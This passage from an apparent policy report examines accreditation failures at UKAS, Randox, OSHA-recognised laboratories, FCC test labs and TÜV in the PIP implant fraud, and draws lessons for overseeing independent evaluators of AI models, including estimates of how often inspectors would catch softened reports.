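A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in 2024, examined how UKAS had assessed BBA, which had certified the tower's Arconic cladding panels, and BRE, a laboratory that carried out large-scale fire tests on walls containing combustible insulation.

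UKAS did not keep to its own timetable. Its policy was to assess each of BBA's 13 product categories at least every four years, but it assessed wall and cladding products only once between 2008 and 2016. It also planned to watch one of BRE's large fire tests every year from 2011, but watched only one, in 2016. The inquiry found that during those years a BRE employee had advised manufacturers on how to do better in its tests. In one case, he knew that a test included extra fire-resistant boards that the report left out. If a UKAS assessor had been at the test, the employee might have given his advice on another day, but the assessor would have had some chance of noticing the boards.

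When UKAS visited BBA, it tended to check general procedures rather than whether the technical judgements were sound. BBA's contract with Arconic listed items such as "behaviour under fire" without describing the checks required, so UKAS could not tell whether BBA's staff had done the work properly.

UKAS also depended heavily on what the assessors it accredited told it. It rarely visited them unannounced, whereas Europe's medical-device certifiers must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers. In 2014 BBA learned of a very serious misstatement about fire performance in one of its certificates. BBA neither told UKAS nor entered the error in its own records, where UKAS could have found it at the next visit.

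The inquiry's account of BRE shows that a problem corrected early can return. In 2012 UKAS threatened not to renew BRE's accreditation unless it improved its internal audits. BRE satisfied UKAS at the next visit and showed some improvement in 2013. By 2014 the audits were late again, and in 2015 BRE was failing to record deficiencies that its own auditors had noted. UKAS never required BRE to find the underlying cause. Each episode could have appeared in annual statistics as a problem found and corrected.

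UKAS's conduct after the fire is harder to excuse, because it then knew exactly where to look. Its assessors visited BBA in July 2017 and required two corrections to the cladding certificate, both of which BBA had already identified. They missed that Arconic's fire certificates covered riveted panels but not cassettes, which are panels folded into trays. The file also contained letters from 2007 in which Arconic negotiated the wording of its certificate. The letters are the same kind of evidence as Calder's comments on Fenwick's drafts, and the inquiry thought UKAS should at least have asked whether such negotiation affected BBA's independence.

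The lead assessor on those visits had worked for BBA until 2012. UKAS allowed this because its policy required a gap of only two years. But the visits covered BBA's work since 2008, including years when he was employed there, and the inquiry called the choice "unwise". Accreditation bodies for AI evaluators would face the same difficulty constantly because technical assessors are scarce. They should probably require an assessor to have left the evaluator before the work under review began, rather than a set number of years before the visit.

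In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew the replacement too. He made many adverse findings at the next assessment, but they concerned BRE's current work, and his points about its history were lost. An inspector needs that history to detect a gradual loss of independence.

The inquiry concluded that UKAS had relied too much on trust, but UKAS deserves some defence. The inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived BBA, and it examined these two organisations because of a disaster, so they are not a fair sample of the thousands of accreditations UKAS oversees. It also considered UKAS's powers surprisingly limited, because UKAS can only suspend or withdraw an accreditation that certifiers hold voluntarily. UKAS says it has since changed its assessment processes.

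### The toxicology laboratories

Randox Testing Services analysed samples for the police, including blood from suspected drug-drivers. Laboratories doing this work check that their instruments measure correctly by running quality-control samples, whose contents they already know. According to Randox, the company investigated an anomaly in one report in January 2017 and found that someone had manipulated the quality-control data. It informed the police, UKAS and the forensic science regulator.

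NPCC's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests* (2017) announced that by May the police believed two people at Randox had manipulated data supporting more than 6,000 samples. The number of affected test results later passed 10,000, including some from an earlier laboratory, Trimega. Your Expert Witness' *Investigation into rogue drug testing continues* reported that Randox's accreditation for one common method had been suspended at its Manchester and Crumlin sites.

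UKAS had accredited the Manchester laboratory's practices, and Randox says that numerous external audits, other forensic laboratories and defence experts had all missed the manipulation. Randox has an obvious interest in saying this, but the suspected manipulation does seem to have lasted a long time. Trimega also had UKAS accreditation, and some of its staff moved to Randox, according to Randox Testing Services' *RTS Update on the Manchester Incident*. As a precaution, officials treated all of Trimega's tests from 2010 to 2014 and most of Randox's drug tests from 2013 to 2017 as potentially unreliable, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Toxicology tests in court proceedings*.

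An assessor who reads quality-control records mainly checks that the results are within limits, and someone who alters the records will make sure that they are. To find the alteration, the assessor would probably have to check the instrument's raw data. An AI evaluator could similarly delete the runs in which a model did something alarming and leave records that look in order. Calder's servers would have a separate record of how many runs Fenwick made. But if the deletions helped Calder, an inspector could not safely rely on Calder to reveal them unless an outside party had witnessed the logs.

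Randox said that it could not vouch for the results in about 10,500 cases, and it agreed to pay for retesting at an estimated cost of £2.5 million. According to Randox's *RTS*, under 10% of retests led to dropped drug-driving cases. Retesting was possible because laboratories had kept samples. Retesting an AI model would likewise require someone to keep the exact version that the evaluator tested.

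Nobody has been convicted. In November 2024 Greater Manchester Police dropped the case against seven suspects, citing an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of funding to analyse them. According to *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024), the regulator had no statutory power to investigate at the time of the discovery and gained it only in July 2022.

### The odds of catching a softened report

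Suppose Fenwick completes ten engagements in a year and softens two of the reports to please the client. An inspector picks three of the ten at random and reads the files, much as the US audit regulator reads the files of completed audits. A softened report still looks professional, so assume that the inspector recognises one only 30% of the time. (This figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.)

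There are 120 ways to choose three reports from ten. In 56 of them the inspector gets no softened report, in another 56 exactly one, and in 8 both. The chance of missing everything is therefore

56/120 + (56/120 × 0.7) + (8/120 × 0.7²) ≈ 0.83

so the inspector catches Fenwick about 17% of the time. The chance depends on the number of files and the inspector's skill as follows:

| Files read | Recognises 30% | Recognises 60% | Recognises 90% |
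|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| 5 | 28% | 52% | 72% |
| 10 | 51% | 84% | 99% |

At the lowest level of skill, even an inspector who reads every file misses Fenwick about half the time. Choosing files more cleverly improves the odds without adding to the reading. If six of the ten engagements were for Calder, including both softened ones, an inspector who read three of those six would have a 28% chance of catching Fenwick, the same as from reading five of the ten at random.

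Repeated visits may help much less when the same inspector makes them all, which is a strong argument for rotating inspectors. If Fenwick softens two reports every year and an inspector has an independent 30% chance of spotting each softened report they read, five yearly visits catch Fenwick 62% of the time. But perhaps 30% of inspectors spot softening reliably and the other 70% never do. Five visits would then catch Fenwick 29% of the time with the same inspector and 58% of the time with a different one each year.

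Whistleblowers could matter more than any of this. If four people at Fenwick know about the softening and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Adding the basic inspection raises the chance of discovery to 46%. The true figure may be lower, since colleagues' decisions are not independent and one person's silence encourages another's. Even so, a confidential reporting line to the accreditation body, rather than to Fenwick's managers, would be cheap.

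If the inspector also wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, about two in five flagged reports will be honest, because honest reports are four times as common as dishonest ones. An accreditation body that knows this will hesitate to suspend an evaluator over one flagged report, particularly if the evaluator is likely to appeal.

### Signs that leave records and signs that don't

An inspector can check all ten engagements, rather than a sample, for financial ties and clauses that let a client block publication. The accounts cover every engagement, and the inspector could read the ten contracts in a day or two. Late edits take longer to check, but they also leave a record in the drafts.

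UKAS's visits to BBA in 2017 suggest that such records are not enough. The letters about the certificate's wording were in the file, but the assessors did not act on them. An accreditation body for AI evaluators could make such evidence harder to overlook by requiring its inspectors to list every substantive change that followed a client's comments. The toxicology case suggests that inspectors should also check at least some records against copies that the evaluator does not control, such as bank statements.

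Tests that nobody proposed leave no such trail. Suppose Fenwick's lead evaluator suspects that a long conversation about virology would reveal something embarrassing about Calder's model, and so never suggests the test. The files contain no deleted result or altered draft for an inspector to find. The inspector's chance of recognising this kind of softening might be 3% instead of 30%, in which case an inspector who read all ten files would catch Fenwick only 6% of the time.

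Inspectors can detect some omitted tests by comparing Fenwick's work across clients and with that of other evaluators. If Fenwick runs long conversations for every other client, or another evaluator used them to test Calder's model, an inspector can ask why Fenwick left them out for Calder. The accreditation body could also require Fenwick to record, before each engagement, which tests it considered and why it rejected any of them. A determined evaluator would leave a test it wanted to avoid off that list too. But if a colleague had already suggested the test, an inspector would have a reasonable chance of finding out by interviewing Fenwick's junior staff without their managers present.

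## OSHA's recognition of private product-testing laboratories

UKAS can only take away an accreditation that assessors hold voluntarily. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, has more power over its assessors. Many OSHA standards require employers to use equipment that a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) has tested and certified, and OSHA decides which laboratories to recognize. A laboratory that loses recognition can no longer sell the certificates those employers need.

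Roughly twenty organisations hold this recognition. Safety+Health's *OSHA removes 16 test standards from testing-lab program list* notes that they are private and that manufacturers hire them. A manufacturer can therefore choose among competing laboratories, which may encourage leniency.

### What 29 CFR 1910.7 requires

eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (29 CFR 1910.7) requires a laboratory to have suitable equipment, trained staff, written procedures, calibration and quality control for each type of product it certifies. After certification, the laboratory must also inspect production runs at factories and check in the field that manufacturers use its mark properly. When OSHA recognized Wyle Laboratories in 1994, it recorded that the laboratory's first inspection of a factory would include the manufacturer's quality control (OSHA, 1994).

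The laboratory must be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. It also needs procedures for producing unbiased reports and for handling complaints and disputes fairly.

A December 1999 directive gave OSHA a way to check whether a laboratory is "completely independent." OSHA's *Electrical Reliability Services, Inc. (ERS) (Formerly Electro-Test, Inc.); Application for Renewal* (2007) lists ties that create a presumption of undue pressure. They include cases where a manufacturer or major user of such products, or a major owner of either, holds more than 2% of the laboratory or provides it with significant financing. The laboratory can rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence.

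This is much stricter than clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025, which doesn't forbid any particular tie. But the list omits ordinary testing fees, which all these laboratories depend on for income. Fenwick could probably earn 60% of its income from Calder without triggering the presumption, unless OSHA treated the fees as financing. Calder would be more likely to trigger it by buying 3% of Fenwick's shares.

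### Getting, keeping and losing recognition

An applicant specifies which equipment it wants to certify and how it will test that equipment. OSHA's staff review the application, visit the laboratory if necessary, and make a recommendation. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding, takes public comments for at least 30 days, and publishes a final decision. The notices can be fairly informative. For example, OSHA's *TUV Rheinland PTL, LLC; Recognition as an NRTL* (2011) goes through the four requirements with examples of how the applicant meets each.

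OSHA recognizes a laboratory for specific test standards at specific sites, and lists any programs under which the laboratory may rely on other parties' work. Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, sought renewal for one site and five standards, including one for information technology equipment. In February 2026 OSHA deleted 16 standards from its list because their issuers had withdrawn them, and modified several laboratories' scopes of recognition.

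Recognition lasts five years. A laboratory must request renewal between nine months and a year before its recognition expires, and the existing recognition continues until OSHA decides. After its first renewal, a laboratory may certify that it still complies instead of applying again. In practice OSHA also relies on audits, which it said in 2007 and 2011 were typically yearly. Laboratories pay the full cost of applications and audits in advance, and one that hasn't paid for an audit 30 days after the due date faces revocation.

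OSHA has often been slow to decide on laboratories' applications for recognition. *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that OSHA had taken between one and five years to approve each of 13 recent applications, against a target of up to 18 months. Safety+Health's *GAO to OSHA* reports that 12 of the 29 applications then pending had waited longer than the five years that recognition lasts. These figures are 14 years old, and OSHA may have become faster since.

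Before revoking recognition, OSHA must give the laboratory a chance to correct or rebut the alleged deficiencies. If the laboratory does neither, OSHA proposes revocation, which takes effect after 60 days unless the laboratory corrects the problem or requests a hearing before a judge. OSHA has to prove its case at that hearing, whereas an applicant has to prove that it deserves recognition, so removing a laboratory is harder than rejecting an applicant.

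OSHA has rarely done it. The regulation dates from 1988, and OSHA's *Organizations No Longer Recognized* names seven organisations that have left. OSHA forced out three of them:

- OSHA's *Applied Research Laboratories, Inc.; Revocation of Recognition* (2008) cites deficiencies in testing and certification that the laboratory had not adequately corrected. It regained recognition in 2018 and gave it up in 2023, when OSHA (2023) reported that it was closing its business.
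- Electrical Reliability Services, formerly Electro-Test, was refused renewal in June 2008 because a manufacturer owned it.
- Wyle lost its recognition in August 2011. OSHA's *Wyle Laboratories, Inc.; Revocation of Recognition* (2011) again cites uncorrected deficiencies.

A fourth laboratory, National Technical Systems, either let its recognition expire or failed to renew it in 2012; the only reason listed is "expiration". The other three left the program voluntarily. Neither revocation notice describes the deficiencies, so outsiders can't tell whether they related to independence.

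If OSHA revokes a laboratory's recognition, the laboratory's new certificates are invalid for OSHA's purposes unless another recognised laboratory takes responsibility for the products, according to OSHA's guidance.

### Two laboratories that got new owners

Electro-Test is the closest case in OSHA's records to an evaluator whose independence weakened just after approval. Emerson Electric, a large manufacturer of electrical equipment, completed its purchase of the laboratory on 4 October 1995. OSHA, unaware of the purchase, published the laboratory's recognition two days later. Electro-Test reported the purchase by letter on 16 October and said that its new board included people from Emerson.

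OSHA's application guide already said that manufacturers of the products to be tested could not own a recognised laboratory. Yet OSHA expanded Electro-Test's scope of recognition in March 1999 and first objected to Emerson's ownership of the laboratory in April 2000, after Electro-Test had applied for renewal. Electro-Test promised not to test products for other Emerson companies and changed its board, but OSHA told it in 2004 that this was not enough. OSHA published a preliminary refusal in 2007 and issued the final one in *Electrical Reliability Services, Inc. (Formerly Electro-Test, Inc.); Denial of Renewal of Recognition* (2008), by which time the five-year recognition had lasted twelve years and eight months.

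The laboratory reported the change itself within a fortnight, so OSHA did not need an inspector to discover it. If OSHA kept to yearly audits, it also visited about four times before it objected. In OSHA's defence, its detailed policy came only in 1999, and the laboratory was entitled to respond at each stage. OSHA made no finding, good or bad, about the laboratory's technical ability, and did not accuse it of favouring Emerson. But the delay gave Emerson plenty of time to obtain favours if it had wanted them.

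Curtis-Straus was a harder case because the conflict of interest was further up the chain of ownership. In 2005 the laboratory became part of Bureau Veritas, whose main owner, the investment company Wendel, also held shares in Legrand, a maker of electrical products. The laboratory argued that nobody would organise "a complex international conspiracy to compromise" it. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC; Application for Renewal of Recognition* (2011) proposed to refuse renewal, partly because the agency lacked the resources to track everything Wendel bought. OSHA also refused to let a laboratory certify its own independence, even though its rules let laboratories certify their own continuing compliance after a first renewal.

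Three years later OSHA changed its mind. Wendel had sold its Legrand shares, but by then it had stakes in other manufacturers, including 98% of a maker of industrial bakery equipment. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) found that the laboratory was still not free of commercial pressures, and renewed its recognition with conditions. Curtis-Straus had to keep its internal safeguards, share no board members with Wendel, and pay an outside monitor to check its clients and their products for links to Wendel and report to OSHA.

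This seems a reasonable compromise, but it added another checker paid by the organisation it checks. Earlier conditions were simpler. When OSHA first recognised Wyle in 1994, it barred the laboratory from certifying equipment that used cabinets made by a sister division, a condition an inspector can check by reading a parts list.

### The FCC's withdrawals over ownership

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which requires electronic devices to be tested before they are sold in the United States, has recently moved much faster. In May 2025 it adopted a rule against recognising laboratories that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. These entities include foreign governments on an official list of adversaries, such as China's. The rule also covers certifiers and the bodies that accredit laboratories.

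On 8 September 2025, the day the process took effect, the FCC announced proceedings against seven laboratories (FCC, 2025). The law firm Cooley counted 15 testing companies affected by that month's notices (*FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs*, 2025). In February 2026, the FCC withdrew recognition from four laboratories in mainland China, according to Broadband Breakfast (*FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’*, 2026).

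FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) withdrew recognition from CTTL, a Beijing laboratory whose tests had contributed to thousands of certifications since 2007, just over five months after the first notice. The commission needed to show only a 10% stake or the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", and CTTL confirmed that the Chinese state owned it entirely. CTTL objected that there was no evidence against its quality or competence, and that it worked strictly under ISO/IEC 17025. The commission did not dispute CTTL's competence, but treated the objection as an argument about policy that it had already settled.

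The FCC's case against another Chinese laboratory, SLG-CPC, rests on its test reports. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that 33 product registrations had apparently relied on identical test reports, often for completely different products. SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed inadequate review by its staff. Applications to the FCC include the laboratories' reports, so investigators could compare them. An authority overseeing AI evaluators could make similar comparisons if it required them to file every report, including the unpublished parts.

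An authority that acts on ties can do so before anyone gets hurt, and it can check a shareholder register instead of reinvestigating old tests. A rule like the FCC's might even cover Fenwick, because it extends to an organisation that another entity finances "in majority part". If a law for AI evaluators applied those words to funding from developers, Fenwick would have passed when Calder supplied 15% of its income and arguably failed when Calder supplied 60%.

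An obvious drawback is that good laboratories lose recognition along with bad ones. By June 2026 the FCC had denied or withdrawn recognition in 23 cases under the rule, but that count does not show how many involved a laboratory that had ever misreported a test. Such rules can also serve other aims. In April 2026 the FCC proposed withdrawing recognition from any laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement with the United States, which looks more like trade policy than a check on trustworthiness. The FCC is also concerned with laboratories' ties to foreign states, while the main worry about AI evaluators is their ties to the companies they test.

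### Mapping the program onto AI evaluators

An authority that recognised AI evaluators in the same way could translate most of OSHA's requirements fairly directly:

| Element | Product-testing laboratory | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Named test standards | Named test protocols, such as automatically scored hacking tasks |
| Capability | Equipment, trained staff, calibration | Validated tasks, secure computing, staff who can get a model to perform at its best |
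| Control after certification | Factory and field inspections | Checks that customers are getting the version tested, with the same safeguards |
| Independence | From manufacturers, sellers and employers using the equipment | From all frontier developers and from major users |
| Complaints | A fair procedure for disputes | The same, open to outside researchers who find a missed capability |
| Site | Each approved laboratory | The evaluator's own secure site and each developer's office where it works |

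The independence requirement would exclude some current evaluators. If Anthropic still holds more than 2% of Goodfire, Goodfire would be presumed to be under pressure even when it assesses OpenAI. Accenture could fail it because it sells services to many large users of AI. The authority would also have to decide whether the free model access METR receives counts as significant financing.

The legal duty OSHA imposes would also need to change, because it falls on the employer who uses the equipment. A similar duty on hospitals or government agencies to use only tested models would create demand for evaluators, but it would not cover a model that a developer uses internally for months before any customer can buy it. Covering that internal use would require placing the duty on the developer.

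The larger difficulties are that product testing has settled standards, stable products and a large market.

OSHA can check a laboratory against published standards that industry, users and government have had a chance to influence. No such standard exists for testing whether a model helps to make a biological weapon. An authority could instead approve dated protocols, perhaps drafted by AISI or its American counterpart, that lapse after a year unless someone shows that they still work on new models. The NRTL regulation lets a laboratory alter a test standard if it notifies OSHA, certifies that the new version is at least as effective, and supplies the data, though OSHA can reject the change. AI evaluators could work under the same rule, but the authority would need staff who can judge the data within days.

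A certified kettle's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight or weaken the filters around it. An evaluator's finding would therefore have to name the exact model version and its safeguards. The developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files. The evaluator could then check that the servers run the same files and repeat a few tests through an ordinary customer account. This would be more work than a factory inspection, but much of it could be automated.

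In 2011 Curtis-Straus had 203 certifications for 78 customers, so it could afford to turn some away. An AI evaluator might have only three customers, and giving one up could cost it a third of its income. OSHA also feared that Wendel might press Curtis-Straus to reject products made by competitors of Wendel's companies. Nearly all frontier developers compete with one another, so an evaluator owned by one of them would still be testing its owner's competitors even if it refused to test its owner's models. A fund administrator like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose is probably the best substitute for a large market, ideally one that also assigns the work. Keeping a second evaluator ready for each type of test would also help, because an authority will hesitate to remove the only one.

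### Features to adopt now

Several parts of the program do not depend on mature science or a large market, and narrow scopes of recognition are the easiest to adopt. An authority could recognise Fenwick for computer-security tasks this year and wait to add biology until Fenwick has validated its methods there. Developers could then advertise Fenwick's evaluations only in the areas where it was recognised.

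Site-level recognition would be useful because AI evaluators increasingly work inside developers' offices. Fenwick may control its own laboratory well but depend on Calder's staff for logs and computing when it works at Calder, so the authority should examine each arrangement separately. It should also list any work that Fenwick may accept from Calder, as OSHA does when a laboratory relies on other parties, so that readers know which results Fenwick produced itself.

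Public notice would take little work. Journalists have already found board ties that an authority might miss, and a comment period would let them and rival evaluators submit such information before a decision. FCC (2026) describes confidential reporting channels that the commission adopted in April for people inside the industry, who may know more but risk more by speaking up. Notices of removal should give reasons, which OSHA did not do in its two revocations.

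The authority should also set a deadline for its decisions, which OSHA's process lacks. Bills in Congress to license AI evaluators could require an evaluator to report any new owner within two weeks, and end its recognition after 90 days unless the authority had decided to continue it. Under that rule, Electro-Test's recognition would have ended in January 1996. A slow authority would sometimes exclude an evaluator over a harmless investment, and losing one would do more harm in a field with so few evaluators. But the evaluator and its clients would have a reason to press for a decision, whereas under OSHA's rules a laboratory with a doubtful owner keeps its recognition while its renewal is pending.

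## The PIP breast implant fraud and the reform of Europe's notified bodies

OSHA recognises laboratories for the whole United States. In the European Union, each member state designates its own certifiers, called notified bodies, and a manufacturer can hire one from any member state. Risky medical devices need a notified body's certificate before sale. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, got its certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. PIP kept them for more than seven years while it filled implants with unapproved industrial silicone.

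### How PIP kept its certificates

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. In October 1997 TÜV approved the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so TÜV also had to review the design file, which listed the filling as a silicone gel from the American company NuSil.

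TÜV Rheinland never tested PIP's implants. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) points out that the rules required it to certify PIP's quality system. TÜV's auditors therefore learned little about the silicone in the implants, just as an ISO/IEC 42006 auditor learns little about how a developer's model behaves.

The purchasing records could still have exposed the fraud, which began in October 2002 according to the criminal investigation. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. Yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. Assuming 300 grams per implant, that would have required six tonnes of gel. PIP deleted its orders of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not alter the figures for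 NuSil gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009.

The auditors missed the gap partly because of how they used the records. TÜV told the court that its auditors work from samples, checking that the manufacturer ordered, received and stored the selected materials by the approved procedure. Genuine orders pass this check no matter how few there are. TÜV also argued that comparing gel purchases with implant production would have been complicated, because PIP bought many other materials and might have had gel in stock, and that only a specific suspicion would have justified the work. That argument is reasonable for a single year of low purchases but weak for 2004, when PIP's stock would have had to cover three years' worth of production.

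TÜV also announced its visits, so PIP's employees could leave the unapproved gel in the open and hide it only when an audit was coming.

Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counted 13 TÜV checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the regulations. The auditors did record serious and recurring departures from the approved quality system, in sterilisation and in handling complaints and incidents. TÜV said PIP had corrected each of them, and the certificates stayed in force.

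Surgeons and informants did more than the auditors to expose PIP. The best account is *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012), in which the French health products agency (AFSSAPS) and the health ministry reviewed their own conduct. Health professionals sent in 8 reports about PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, and 29 of the 2009 reports involved ruptures. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. In late 2009 the agency summoned PIP, found some of its answers inconsistent, and requested an inspection for March 2010. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) describes how the inspectors noticed six discarded plastic containers of Silopren, an industrial silicone. AFSSAPS suspended the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day.

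*French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (Jeanneaud, 2013) put the number of women affected at about 300,000 worldwide, while *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (FDAnews, 2015) put it at more than 400,000 in 68 countries. About 30,000 of the women were French, and more than 18,000 of these had their implants removed by 2018. AFSSAPS found that the gel varied from batch to batch and irritated tissue in tests on rabbits, but experts found no evidence of added cancer risk.

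Australia's regulator put PIP implants on its register in September 2009 on the basis of the European certificate, according to a timeline from the Parliament of Australia. The French inspection took place six months later.

### What the courts expected of TÜV

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

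The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, note that the ruling left national courts to decide whether patients can claim damages directly from the notified body.

National courts then reached opposite conclusions. In Germany, more than 240 decisions favoured TÜV, and TÜV says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

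The French litigation has been much less favourable to TÜV. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held it liable, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in July 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed the appeal ruling in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown TÜV that PIP's gel purchases bore no relation to its implant sales. Under the resulting rule, as summarised by Jones Day (2019), a notified body with evidence of a problem should inspect the devices, check raw-material records and visit unannounced.

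Two appeal courts found TÜV at fault in 2021 but disagreed about when its fault began. In Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each. They rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. This court held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris appeal court held it responsible from September 2006, almost two years after the audit at which TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases.

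In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been negligent, but ruled that each appeal court had contradicted its own findings about the dates. It sent the remaining questions to a court in Lyon, whose judgments may face further appeals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings, both from 2024, that a certifier can be liable for failing to make such inspections. The final total of TÜV's damages is not known. In one small case, 13 women won an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

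Under the Schmitt rule, a certifier may never have to compare purchases with production, because that duty arises only when it has evidence of a problem, and the evidence may have to come from the comparison itself. The French judges avoided this difficulty by relying on the auditors' own statements that they had checked the purchasing records. A law on AI evaluators could avoid it by requiring a few specific comparisons in every audit, such as one between the models running on Calder's servers and the models for which Calder has test records.

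### Who was watching TÜV

TÜV failed to notice what PIP was doing, and the national authorities did little to check TÜV. Under the rules of the time, a notified body answered to the authority that had appointed it, which for TÜV was in Germany. AFSSAPS's *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012) explains that the notified body had to tell that authority about certificates it granted, changed or refused, but had to send in its audit reports only if the authority asked.

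AFSSAPS therefore received none of TÜV's annual reports on PIP. It had inspected PIP in June 2001, found a significant number of discrepancies, accepted the company's answers and scheduled no further inspection. AFSSAPS had no power over TÜV, and the German authority that could inspect TÜV had no particular reason to look at one French factory.

Independence weakened gradually. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) describes how auditors from TÜV's French sister company carried out or joined the audits and signed all but one of the final reports. They played down the problems they had recorded and recommended keeping the certificate. The French company also managed PIP's commercial relations with the German notified body and set the notified body's fee. The Paris judges found that the French company had grown progressively closer to PIP since 1997.

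TÜV's appeal lists some of the evidence behind that finding. Two auditors had handled the finances as well as the audits, and an auditor had attended a training course at PIP, for which PIP received a 31% discount. TÜV replied that none of this proved a lack of independence and that most of it dated from after 2006. The later dates offer little reassurance if the question is whether independence declined over time. The German authority could have inspected the contracts and invoices, but its only known intervention was a 2007 query about the slow handling of incident reports.

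AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think a surprise visit would have exposed such an elaborate fraud. The French courts concluded that one would necessarily have revealed the unapproved gel, because employees needed a warning to hide it. The courts seem more likely to be right, because they had evidence from the criminal investigation, while AFSSAPS worked only from its archives and had to explain its own nine-year gap between inspections.

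### The reforms of 2013 and 2017

The EU first tightened its existing rules. From 2013, experts from other member states and the European Commission joined the national authority whenever it assessed a notified body (a "joint assessment"). Foreign experts have less reason than the national authority to be lenient with a certifier that brings business to the authority's country. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years.

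Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the old directive, went further and required every notified body to apply for designation again, even if it had certified devices for decades. A joint assessment team, normally of three experts, examines each applicant together with the national authority. A notified body must have its own staff with clinical expertise and document why each person is qualified for the devices they assess.

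After designation, the national authority must visit the notified body at least once a year, observe its staff auditing manufacturers and review a sample of its files. The joint team originally had to return for a full reassessment after three years and every four years after that. The Commission later extended both intervals to five years to save time.

Several of the rules for audits of manufacturers would have been awkward for PIP:

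| At PIP | Under Regulation 2017/745 |
|---|---|
| TÜV announced its visits | At least one unannounced audit every five years |
| TÜV never tested an implant | Auditors test a sample of devices at unannounced audits |
| Nobody compared gel with implants | For the highest risk class, auditors check where appropriate that quantities of material match finished devices |
| The audit company grew close to PIP | A lead auditor normally stays with a manufacturer for at most three years in a row |

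The requirement of at least one unannounced audit every five years is binding, but it calls for less frequent audits than the earlier recommendation did. PIP's fraud lasted about seven and a half years, so at least one such audit would have taken place during it. If audits come exactly five years apart and a fraud can start at any time, the average wait for the next audit is two and a half years.

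The rotation rule applies to individuals, so a lead auditor can hand over to a colleague and the firm keeps the client and the fee. At PIP the close relationship was between two companies, so rotating auditors would not have ended it.

### Fewer certifiers and a long queue

The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. Only 20 had been designated under the new regulation when it began to apply in May 2021. The number rose to 36 by January 2023 and about 50 by 2025.

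These totals are a weak measure of how many bodies the authorities removed for poor work, because some left by choice. LRQA, for example, announced in 2019 that it would stop certifying medical devices for the EU market. British bodies lost their status because of Brexit, whatever their quality, although BSI carried on through its Dutch company. A body that expected to fail the new assessment could also have left without applying.

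The effect on manufacturers is better documented. When the Commission proposed extending the deadlines in January 2023, it reported that 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. Even though one new certificate can replace several old ones, 7,000 would have been too few.

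In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline because of the queue for the stricter checks. The new deadline was the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. Devices could therefore stay on sale for years with certificates issued under the old, weaker oversight.

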